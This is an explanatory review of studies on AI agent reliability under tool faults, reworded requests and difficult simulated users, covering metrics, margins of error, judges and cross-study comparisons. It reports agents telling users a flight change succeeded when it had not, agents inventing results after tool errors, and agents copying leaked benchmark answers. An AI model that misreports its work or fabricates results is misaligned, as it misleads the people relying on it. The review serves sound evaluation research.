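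Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies in the harness. One resent lost messages and discarded duplicates. The other checked whether a message contained the necessary evidence and fetched it again if not. Of 106 failures, the first remedy fixed 68% and the second fixed the remaining 32%, with no overlap. The exact shares depend on which faults the researchers injected, but the lack of overlap makes sense because the first remedy corrects problems with delivery and the second corrects problems with content, such as a wrong price.

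The second remedy works only if the harness returns to a reliable source, because another copy of a corrupted message contains the same error. Fetching evidence only when the check failed, instead of every time, cut requests in fault-free sequential runs by 15% without lowering success.

### Finding the fault afterwards

When an agent gives a wrong result, a developer has to find the step that went wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* measures how well language models can do this from a trace, the detailed log of a run. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 275 traces from five systems of cooperating agents. Each system handled five requests eleven times, once with each of ten types of fault and once without a fault. The researchers removed all signs of the injection from the traces, then asked five models to name the type of fault and the component where it occurred.

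The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault type as its first guess in 24.8% of faulty traces, versus about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of cases and got both right in 22%. When a tool returned an explicit error, the model listed the correct fault type among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 traces. It did so in only 4 of 25 traces with corrupted tool output, and in 1 of 25 where a safety check wrongly let a request through.

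Some of these failures reflect the models' limits more than a lack of evidence in the logs. An endless loop left at least three identical tool calls in the trace, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro included the loop among its guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. A short program could count the repeated calls, though the study didn't test one. A corrupted output is harder to detect in principle, because a plausible wrong price looks like any other price.

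The researchers also gave some models a second trace of the same request without the fault. With this clean trace, a 14-billion-parameter model included the right fault in its top three guesses 10.7 percentage points more often. The clean trace helped most with oversized tool responses, which are easy to spot next to a normal one, but it made the models slightly worse at recognizing corrupted output. A developer investigating Ana's booking would rarely have a matching clean trace, and rerunning the request to get one could buy another ticket.

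## How a drop in reliability is calculated and checked

Network errors cut an agent's success rate on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%, and reworded requests cut Gemini's success rate in ReliabilityBench from 96.9% to 88.1%. Both agents lost about 9 percentage points, but that was 70% of the WebArena agent's successes and only 9% of Gemini's. Both papers sometimes write "%" for percentage points. Gupta calls Gemini's 8.8-point drop an "8.8% decline". Kara and colleagues write "over 70%" for the relative drop on WebArena, but "4%" for a gain of about 4 points from a better prompt.

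### Points, per cent and ratios

The table applies four measures to these two results. In the formulas, p₀ is the success rate under normal conditions and p₁ is the rate under stress.

| Measure | Formula | Kara and colleagues, WebArena | Gupta, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | p₀ − p₁ | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Relative drop | (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ | 70% | 9% |
| Robustness ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.30 | 0.91 |
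| Growth in failures | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 1.1 times | 3.8 times |

The drop in points is the number of extra failures per 100 tasks, so it is the easiest measure to convert into a cost. However, an agent's score can't drop by more than its starting value, so weak agents tend to look robust on this measure. The WebArena agent would have dropped only 12.4 points even if it had failed every task.

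The relative drop avoids that problem but becomes unstable when the starting success rate is low. On REAL, network errors reduced completed tasks from 19 to 5, out of 112. One more success under network errors would have lowered the relative drop by 5 percentage points.

The relative drop can also make a serious change look minor if the agent nearly always worked before. Gemini failed in 5 of 160 runs with the original wording and in 19 of 160, nearly four times as many, with the heaviest rewording. That increase could cause Ana real trouble if she has stopped checking her bookings because they almost always go through.

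Another option is to compare the odds of success, the number of successes per failure. The odds fell by a factor of about 3.7 on WebArena and 4.2 in Gupta's test, so the two drops look similar again on this scale. No single measure is right for every purpose, but a reader who has both success rates can calculate all of them. The choice of measure also matters when comparing two users whose agents start from different success rates.

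### Why a capped ratio is biased

Rabanser and colleagues use the robustness ratio with a cap at 1, separately for faults, changed environments and paraphrased requests:

R = min(p₁ / p₀, 1)

Capping the ratio at 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1, like the paper's other metrics, but it also makes an unaffected agent look slightly affected on average, because random error can lower the score but can't raise it above 1. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% with or without faults. In one experiment it happens to score 80% without faults and 84% with them, which gives a ratio of 1.05 that the cap lowers to 1. In another it scores 80% without faults and 76% with them, which gives 0.95. The two ratios average 1.00 without the cap and 0.975 with it.

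This bias shrinks as the number of runs grows. The agent in this example would average about 0.97 with 100 independent runs per condition and about 0.95 with 26. Averaging over several models or kinds of stress doesn't remove the bias, because the cap can only lower a score. A capped score of 0.95 from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the stress did any harm. The cap also hides real improvements, such as those from a paraphrase that is clearer than the original request. Reporting the uncapped ratio with its margin of error avoids both problems.

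### The margin of error

Each of Gupta's two success rates comes from n = 160 runs. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the drop is:

SE = √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n] = √[(0.969 × 0.031 + 0.881 × 0.119) / 160] ≈ 0.029

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives a drop of about 3 to 14 points for Gupta and about 6 to 12 points for the 660 WebArena tasks. The intervals for the relative drops are roughly 3% to 15% for Gupta and 54% to 81% for WebArena. The two experiments don't differ measurably in points, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between their relative drops.

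Gupta's runs aren't really independent, because each of the 20 tasks was run eight times. If two tasks accounted for all 14 extra failures, with seven each, an interval based on the drop for each task would run from about −4 to 21 points, which includes zero. The interval would narrow to about 6 to 11.5 points if 14 different tasks had each failed once more.

Failures seem more likely to cluster in a few tasks. Gupta reports that agents failed travel tasks because they didn't provide payment information, a mistake an agent could easily repeat whenever it attempts the same task. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 3 to 14 points. Running the same 20 tasks more times would do little to reduce it, but adding new tasks would help.

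Charts should also state what their error bars represent. The bars in Rabanser and colleagues' charts extend one standard error on each side of the estimate, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

### Repeated runs and the reliability surface

Stress can lower pass^k much more than it lowers the success rate on one run. If Gemini had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^8, the probability of succeeding eight times in a row, would fall from 0.969^8 ≈ 78% to 0.881^8 ≈ 36%, a drop of about 41 points. But if some tasks always failed and the rest always succeeded, pass^8 would fall only from 97% to 88%. Gupta ran each combination of task, agent and condition only twice, which is too few runs to tell which case is closer to the truth.

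To estimate pass^k directly, researchers need at least k runs of each task in each condition. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, pass² is 6/10, or 60%.

Consistency needs a separate measure because pass^k is zero both for an agent that always fails and for one that sometimes succeeds but never k times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. A fault that makes a task impossible can therefore raise this score, so it is useful only alongside the success rate.

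Gupta combines repetition, rewording and faults in what he calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with rewording at level ε and faults at level λ

Testing these together can show when one problem makes another worse. If an unusual wording leads Ana's agent to make two extra searches, it has two more chances to encounter a timeout. Separate tests of rewording and timeouts would miss this.

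For each model, Gupta measured six points on the surface, combining three levels of rewording with two levels of faults, all with k = 2. Each point has 40 pairs of runs, so pass² can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points. The 96.88% he reports for the point without stress and the 84.0% for the point with the most stress are therefore both impossible. The published surface is better as an illustration of the method than as a measurement.

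He also reduces the surface to a single number, its volume, by integrating over k, ε and λ. The formula covers ε and λ from 0 to 1, but he tested no values above 0.2, so his volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion are presumably averages over the tested points. These averages give mild and severe conditions equal weight, even if users rarely encounter the severe ones.

The slopes of the surface are also hard to interpret. Reflexion lost 10 points as λ rose from 0 to 0.2, a slope of −0.5 per unit of λ. Gupta gives it as −0.5 per 0.1, which is ten times too steep. Rewording (ε) and faults (λ) also have no common unit, like the two kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench, so the slopes do not support his conclusion that agents lose reliability faster under faults than under rewording.

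### Control runs and delivery of the fault

Even a precisely measured drop may not come from the fault that the researchers meant to test. Kara and colleagues ran two controls, one without their proxy and one with the proxy but no faults. Without the second control, they could have mistaken problems caused by the proxy for the effects of a network error. Half of the runs in Gupta's 96.9% baseline had tool faults, so it isn't a fault-free rate, but the comparison is still fair because every level of rewording had the same mix of runs with and without faults.

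Keeping only the tasks that an agent completed in a single control run can also make a fault look more harmful than it is. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance on each of 100 tasks, and researchers keep only the 70 that it completes on its first attempt. If it tries those 70 again with no fault, it will complete only about 49. Researchers who injected a fault on the second attempt could therefore attribute about 21 failures to the fault that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, they need to run the selected tasks again without the fault.

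The injector may also deliver far fewer faults than it is set to inject. Rabanser and colleagues set theirs to inject a fault into 20% of calls. But in their published pseudocode, the injector retries the call up to three times before it returns an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so the agent receives a fault on only about 2% of calls. Over five calls, it would encounter at least one fault about 10% of the time, compared with 67% if every injected fault reached the agent.

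According to the paper's text, the agent makes these retries, so the code used in the study may differ from the pseudocode. If the code matches the pseudocode, the near-perfect fault robustness of most models in the study is weak evidence that they handle errors well.

### Whether the agent saw evidence against the fault

Suppose Ana asks her agent to change a flight. The airline's tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged, and the agent tells Ana that the change went through. *SSCBench* provides a method for telling whether the agent had already seen evidence to the contrary, based on the order of four moments in a run:

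- T_F is when the tool returns the false information.
- T_E is when the agent has received enough evidence to contradict it.
- T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or a tool call, whether correctly or not.
- T_U is when the agent first treats the false version as true.

A run supports the claim that an agent ignored contradicting evidence only if that evidence arrived before the agent used the fact (T_E < T_S). The evidence must also meet five criteria:

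- **Authority:** Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false information.
- **Entity:** It concerns the same thing, such as Ana's reservation and not another customer's.
- **Scope:** It concerns the same request or state. A reservation read before the attempted change can't show whether the change worked.
- **Independence:** The injector hasn't altered it to agree with the false information.
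- **Sufficiency:** It contradicts the false information using only what the agent has seen or can know about the task and its tools.

The researchers accepted a test case only if they could show that a sequence of ordinary tool calls would expose the fault before the agent used the affected fact. They built 30 such cases for each of four silent faults, using the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. They tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received a faulty case only if it had first completed the normal version of the task. The selection problem described above matters less here because the study mainly measures whether the agent accepted the false information, not whether it completed the task.

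The fault reached the agent in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. The main analysis uses the first run of each case with each model, which gives 536 runs. The table leaves out five of these because the agent never used the altered fact, so they provide no evidence of how it would use it. The acceptance figure for ordered items also leaves out control cases and runs that the researchers couldn't classify.

| Fault | Where the agent could find the contradiction | Evidence arrived before use | Agent accepted the false fact |
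|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | In the same reply, which also gives the outbound flight | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type changed | In the same reply, which keeps the payment identifier | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item changed | In the shop's product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| Flight change reported but not made | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

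The return dates are the clearest evidence of agents overlooking a contradiction. Every agent had both the outbound and return dates, but none detected that the return date came before the outbound date.

In the flight-change runs, the agent believed the false confirmation 101 times. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. Readers given only the total could wrongly conclude that agents usually ignored the evidence, when in 84 of the runs the agent had not yet seen the reservation.

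DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted the false confirmation in every run. DeepSeek never saw the unchanged reservation that contradicted it, and Terra saw it beforehand in only 2 of 25 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation first in all 29 runs and was misled in only one. Failing to check is still a weakness, and it would misinform Ana just as overlooking the contradiction would, but the remedies differ. A harness that automatically rereads the reservation could help an agent that doesn't check, but it may not help one that overlooks what it reads.

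Whether agents checked the reservation also depended on the interface. When the researchers removed a cue to read it back, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. None of those 18 checks came before the agent used the false confirmation, and agents accepted the confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76. When the researchers repeated runs with the same model and test case, the evidence reached the agent at a different stage in 11 of 89 model-case combinations, so each run has to be classified separately.

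Agents that saw contradicting evidence in time were misled less often, but this doesn't prove that the evidence protected them, since a careful agent may both check more and trust less. A paired experiment gives better support for a protective effect. When the researchers removed the contradiction by making the reservation record agree with the false confirmation, the number of misled runs rose from 47 to 56 out of 56.

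A test that checks only the end of a conversation misses false confirmations that the agent has stopped endorsing by then. This happened in 26 of the 27 runs in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late. Of the 17 runs in which it had seen the reservation in time and still got it wrong, 14 ended with the same mistake. A late correction is useful, but Ana may already have cancelled her hotel because the agent told her that the flight had changed.

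### Judges and answer keys

An experiment also needs a way to recognize failure. An end-state check like Gupta's always gives the same final state the same score, but it misses errors in anything it doesn't cover. After Ana's failed flight change, a check of the reservation alone would give the same failing score to an agent that truthfully reports the problem and one that falsely claims success.

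Language models used as judges can read the whole conversation, but they also make mistakes. In *SSCBench*, three people independently labelled 120 faulty runs, and a fourth settled any disagreements. A model judge found 56% of the runs in which the agent had accepted the false information, and 83% when it was also given a description of the fault and the evidence against it. Even with this description, it wrongly labelled the agent as misled in 16 of the 20 faulty runs it judged where the agent had not been. It made this mistake in only 5 of 32 normal runs. The judge often seemed to detect the fault and then label the agent as misled because of it, which would make careful agents seem less reliable than they are.

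AgentRx, a tool for analysing failed runs, found at least 90% of the runs in which false tool replies misled the agent when the log contained contradicting evidence, but only 9% when it didn't. A simpler program that checked the format of tool replies found none of these runs, because all the false replies were well-formed.

Even a small error rate in the judge can distort a relative drop. If a judge wrongly passed 5% of failed runs, success rates of 12.4% and 3.7% would appear as 16.8% and 8.5%. The drop in points would barely change, from 8.7 to 8.3, but the relative drop would shrink from 70% to 49%. If faults also led agents to invent convincing results, the judge might pass a larger share of failed runs when faults are present, which would hide more of the drop. Kara and colleagues used text and web-address matching on WebArena but model judges on REAL and WebVoyager, so part of the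 difference between those benchmarks may come from the scoring.

The benchmark's answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues cite Cuadron and colleagues (2025), who found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 26. When they compared the two sets, success rates were clearly higher on the 26 tasks, but robustness wasn't consistently better.

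Arithmetic may explain why. Suppose faults lower an agent's success rate on the 26 sound tasks from 80% to 60%, and the agent always fails the 24 faulty ones because their answer keys are wrong. Its success rate over all 50 tasks then falls from 41.6% to 31.2%. The drop in points is about half as large, but the robustness ratio is 0.75 in both cases. But other mistakes could distort the ratio. For example, if an answer key wrongly requires a booking to stay unchanged, an agent will pass when a fault stops it from doing anything.

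Removing faulty tasks also leaves a smaller sample. When 26 tasks are run once each, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which reduces the error from random variation between runs of the same task, but not the error from having so few tasks.

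## How large the drops are across studies and models

Reported drops range from zero to 95% of an agent's successes. The table below lists results from the studies described so far, in order of relative drop. Two rows come from an experiment in *AgentFaultBench*, where agents worked in an isolated installation of GitLab, a program for managing software projects. They had to read some files, open exactly one issue (an entry in the project's list of problems) and write a report. In these two rows, a rate limit stopped agents from creating the issue for one second.

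| Study | Disturbance | Model | Before | After | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentFaultBench* | One-second rate limit, harness retries once | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error on first call, prompt warns of faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.5% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Gupta | Reworded requests | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% | 8.8 | 9% |
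| Wang and colleagues | User-noise, τ²-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 9 | 11% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixed disturbances on web pages | GPT-5.5 | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Tool-noise, τ²-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 20 | 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | Paraphrased household goals | Trained 7-billion-parameter agent | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0 | 35% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error on first call, no warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 28.0 | 36% |
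| *AgentFaultBench* | One-second rate limit, no automatic retry | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 58% | 42 | 42% |
| Liu and colleagues | Blocked web pages | GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 39.8 | 42% |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly permanent tool faults | gpt-oss-20B and 120B | 8.08 out of 10 | 3.23 out of 10 | 4.85 | 60% |
| Kara and colleagues | Network errors, WebArena | GPT-4o | 12.4% | 3.7% | 8.7 | 70% |
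| Kara and colleagues | Network errors, WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 42% | 2% | 40 | 95% |

An average of the last column would mean very little because the rows don't all measure the same thing. Iannillo's figures are scores given by a judge, Wu's count a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeded, and each study uses different tasks.

Comparing rows that share a model and a fault is more informative. GPT-4o mini lost 42 points under a one-second rate limit, and one automatic retry by the harness removed the whole drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points when first calls returned errors, but only 1.5 points when its prompt included a warning that tools might fail. On WebVoyager, an instruction to refresh the page apparently restored nearly all of the successes lost in the 95% drop. A published drop therefore depends on the harness, the prompt and the chosen faults as well as the model, and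 it may be a poor measure of the model alone.

### Fifteen models under one protocol

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, used the same method to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 26 verified airline tasks of τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires an agent to search the web, read files and run code. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers reduced random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which makes the model choose the most likely next piece of text.

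GPT-4o then rewrote each task five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In separate tests, the researchers injected tool faults, renamed data fields and changed formats, such as turning a departure time of "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM".

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, gives robustness ratios, capped at 1, for all 15 agents. The averages in this table are simple means over the agents.

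| Disturbance | Lowest ratio | Average | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats and tool interfaces | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased requests | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 with tool faults, but none did with paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because it suggests that agents can handle real technical failures but have trouble with a change of wording. Paraphrases hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm to a τ-bench airline agent because it has only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on the wrong web search. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

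Some of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the original tasks. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and its paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two of the steps. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only checks they describe removed formatting errors and very short outputs. Easier paraphrases would offset some of the harm from harder ones, so the effect of wording could be larger than the table suggests. Paraphrases that lost information would make the effect look larger than it is.

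### Accuracy and overall reliability

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Its overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency measures whether repeated runs give similar results, and predictability measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches whether its answer is right. According to Princeton, each new model was noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

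The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. About four-fifths of that difference in reliability comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81. Robustness rises only from 0.92 to 0.97, partly because it is already near its maximum. The slow growth of overall reliability is therefore weak evidence about whether newer agents handle faults better.

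Gains in reliability and accuracy are also hard to compare because the two scores have different starting points. An agent that fails every task gets zero for accuracy but full marks for consistent outcomes. A gain of 0.16 in reliability might therefore be more substantial than it looks next to a gain of 63 points in accuracy.

Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability rise together, with a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between accuracy and robustness to paraphrases is only about 0.1, so more accurate agents were hardly better at handling new wordings. However, 15 agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

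The team also corrected its GAIA test before the final version, so figures from the study's earlier versions are less trustworthy. Agents had been able to open a folder containing the answers or find copies of the benchmark online. Copying answers makes an agent look robust as well as accurate, because it works however the user words the question. The harness also lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that included one.

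### Why the studies disagree about tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues found that tool faults were mostly harmless and that changes in wording were a bigger problem, while Wang and colleagues found that noise from tools did more harm than noise from users. Iannillo and colleagues found that tool faults cut scores by more than half, regardless of model size.

The first two studies found similar drops when the user's wording changed, but different drops when tools were faulty. Both tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. With user-noise on τ²-Bench, these models kept 84% to 93% of their normal success, within Princeton's range of 76% to 96% for paraphrases. With tool-noise, they kept 53% to 75%, while every agent on Princeton's tracker kept at least 81% under tool faults.

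The same four models look robust in one study and fragile in the other, which also rules out model generation as the main explanation. The tasks differ somewhat, since τ²-Bench is a successor to τ-bench and the tracker's scores also reflect GAIA. But the gap is large, and Rabanser and colleagues report fault scores close to 1 for τ-bench itself.

**Explicit or silent faults.** About 90% of the faults in Princeton's mix produce an error or a timeout, and agents notice such faults far more often than silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on 24 tasks from a tool-use benchmark. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong, so some of their apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms.

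But the visibility of faults can't fully explain why the studies disagree. Wang and colleagues report that failed tool calls, the most obvious kind of tool-noise, did the most damage and brought average performance down to 0.31. Explicit errors also make up 71% of the faults in Iannillo's mix. So the same broad kind of fault was nearly harmless in the Princeton study and very harmful in the other two. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also found that agents sometimes invent a result even after receiving an error message.

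The duration of a fault clearly affects recovery, since Zhu and colleagues' agents recovered far less often from explicit errors on every call than from errors on the first call only. Princeton's injector decides at random, separately for each call, whether to inject a fault, so a second attempt will probably work. In Iannillo's mix, 91% of faults are permanent. Wang and colleagues don't sort their faults by duration, but their examples of failed calls, such as uninitialized tools and inaccessible services, sound more like outages than brief interruptions.

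*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* also suggests that a single fault usually does little lasting damage. Each fault occurred once, and then the tool worked normally. To measure recovery, the study compared the system's final state with the state the same model reached in a run without faults. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and the match rate wasn't clearly lower when one run had a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. But this test misses some harm from wrong values, because an agent could tell a customer the wrong price and still leave the booking system in the right state.

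The exception was a message that a tool was unavailable, after which agents reached the expected state in only 39.9% of trials. The tool would have worked on the next call, so the agents may have taken the message literally and stopped trying. Bad timing is an unlikely explanation, because renamed parameters affected the same kind of essential tool at about the same point in the task. If the agents did stop trying, a fault's apparent duration can matter as much as its actual duration.

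If Princeton ran its fault injector as published, the injector retried failed calls itself, outside the model, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. Even an agent that failed every task in which it encountered a fault would then keep 81% of its normal success on tasks with ten tool calls, the same as the lowest fault score on the tracker.

*AgentFaultBench* tested automatic retries. Without them, GPT-4o mini reached the right final state in 14 of 24 runs with a one-second rate limit and in 11 of 24 with a five-second limit. With one retry, it succeeded in all 24 runs under each limit. In a harder test, the server rejected the first three attempts to change anything. GPT-4o mini failed all 24 runs with or without the retry, because the retry was only the second attempt and was also rejected.

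The three studies therefore conflict mainly because they differ in how many faults reach the model and how long those faults last. How visible a fault is strongly affects whether an agent notices it, but doesn't explain why explicit errors had such different effects across the studies. Researchers could test this directly by rerunning Princeton's agents with the injector's retries switched off, once with brief faults and once with permanent ones.

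### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never makes a mistake, since it always produces the same outcome and can state full confidence every time and be right. They compare it to a perfectly accurate classifier, which is automatically fair because no group suffers more errors than another.

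They reply that current models are far from perfect, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, if two models have the same accuracy but one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, users can learn to avoid only the first model's failures. A model can also do well on a benchmark and then lose much of its accuracy when the input changes slightly.

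The argument about robustness could have been stronger. Perfect accuracy under normal conditions guarantees consistency under those conditions, but not when conditions change. An agent could book every flight correctly while the search tool works and none after a timeout. The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for someone with a fixed need, such as Ana, who cares whether agents become reliable at booking flights even if researchers have moved on to harder tasks.

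The best evidence for the objection comes from explicit errors that still allow the agent to finish the task. In a later experiment, *AgentFaultBench* gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model the same automatic recovery and neutral reminder to continue. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recorded recoverable case, while GPT-4o mini completed 5 of the 12 cases in which a request had never been sent. GPT-6.1 Sol also succeeded in at least 17 runs in which the server had rejected the first three changes. GPT-4o mini had failed every time under that fault in an earlier test with somewhat different settings.

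These tasks were still easy, because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report and the agent only had to carry out the steps. They were also all variations on one GitLab workflow. The results show that newer models can get past some faults that stopped an older one, but they don't show whether the models would do so when they also have to decide what to do.

Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that models with higher normal success keep a larger share of it under noise, although the researchers conclude that reasoning ability and robustness aren't closely related. Across the 25 rows of their main table, the correlation between normal success on τ²-Bench and the share kept under tool-noise is about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning kept 67%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept 78%. There are clear exceptions, such as Qwen3-Max with reasoning,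 which had the highest normal success (87%) but kept only 64% of it. The most robust model was o3, even though the researchers had tuned the noise against a strong agent such as o3.

The most direct evidence against a benefit from size comes from Iannillo and colleagues, who found no measurable difference in robustness between models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. But the two models also scored almost the same on these tasks without faults, 8.13 and 8.37 out of 10 on completed runs, so the experiment hardly tested whether stronger models are more robust. Under faults, nearly all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit, perhaps partly because the consumer computers running the models were slow. When the larger model did finish, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's, at 3.68 against 3.26.

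Rabanser and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and found that robustness generally improves with model size and, on GAIA, has improved over time. However, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help agents detect faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same three families. The reasoning models detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result didn't improve detection either.

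Newer models still fail when a fault is silent or an obstacle persists. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 failed on the impossible return dates in *SSCBench*, and GPT-6.1 Sol often failed on Liu and colleagues' blocked web pages. The Princeton tracker can't yet show whether the latest releases are more robust to rewording, because its newest model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

A stronger model can also remain sensitive to messages from its harness. In the GitLab tasks, *AgentFaultBench* compared the neutral reminder with advice on how to recover. In 17 of 215 pairs of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol failed with the advice but succeeded with the reminder, and the reverse never happened. All 17 failures came from bursts of server errors. GPT-4o mini had a similar problem with rate limits. The advice it received ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained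 blocked. In all 20 runs that it lost with this advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported that it could not finish.

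## How different kinds of users change an agent's results

Most of the drops compared so far come from tests in which the user sends only the first request, or in which the agent talks to only one kind of simulated customer. Real customers vary more. One might give every detail of a booking at once, while another writes "need berlin fri", asks about restaurants, and swears when the search takes too long.

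An agent can do worse for one user than for another even when faults affect both equally. Suppose that with working tools it completes 90% of Ana's bookings and 80% of Ben's. If timeouts lower these rates to 80% and 70%, both fall by 10 points, and Ben gets worse service with or without the fault. If the rates fall to 80% and 50%, Ben's drop is three times as large as Ana's, so his way of asking has amplified the fault's effect. Distinguishing these cases requires each user's success rate with and without the fault, but studies of user types usually report only the rates without it.

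### How a simulator gets a personality

A user simulator gets a goal, such as booking the cheapest flight to Berlin, and a description of how to behave. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a test framework from the payments company PayPal, starts with the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality. Each simulated user has a score from 0 to 1 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The software turns each score into a phrase in the simulator's prompt. For example, agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging".

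*Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (2024) drew its user traits from real conversations between people and an assistant. Traits such as cooperativeness affect what the simulated user is likely to do next. A user with low tolerance for mistakes ends the conversation sooner, so an error that only delays one user's task can end another's.

A difficult personality can also spoil the test, because a simulator that is busy being rude may forget to mention the travel date. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, guarded against this by splitting each customer's goal into pieces of information and tracking which ones the customer had passed on. If a message breaks off in mid-sentence, the customer supplies the missing piece later. The researchers also reran any conversation in which the agent never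 got all the facts. Their impatient customer works as follows:

1. The customer begins politely.
2. After each reply, the simulator checks whether the agent has admitted a failure, or has everything it needs and still hasn't finished.
3. Each time either happens, the chance of an outburst rises.
4. In an outburst, the customer abuses the agent, threatens it or tells it to hurry.
5. Every later message is cynical.

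Ana's and Ben's conversations can therefore start the same way and diverge at the first setback. When the agent reports that the €84 fare is no longer available, Ana asks for the next cheapest, but Ben tells it to stop wasting his time. The agent apologizes, which uses a turn without getting him closer to a ticket, and the delay can make him lose his temper again. All five agents in the study apologized far more to impatient customers, and each had only 30 steps to finish a task.

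### The same tasks with different users

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark built around the user, has GPT-4o play travellers who start with a vague request and only hint at what they want. A traveller who prefers direct flights might say that her schedule is packed. The models' answers matched all of a traveller's intents only about 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. As the agent, GPT-4o chose a suitable option for 36% of items such as flights and hotels when it could name only one, and included a suitable option for 73% when it could name several. These results show how much an agent can miss when its tools work well enough to offer a right answer, but they don't compare kinds of users, because all the travellers withheld information in the same way.

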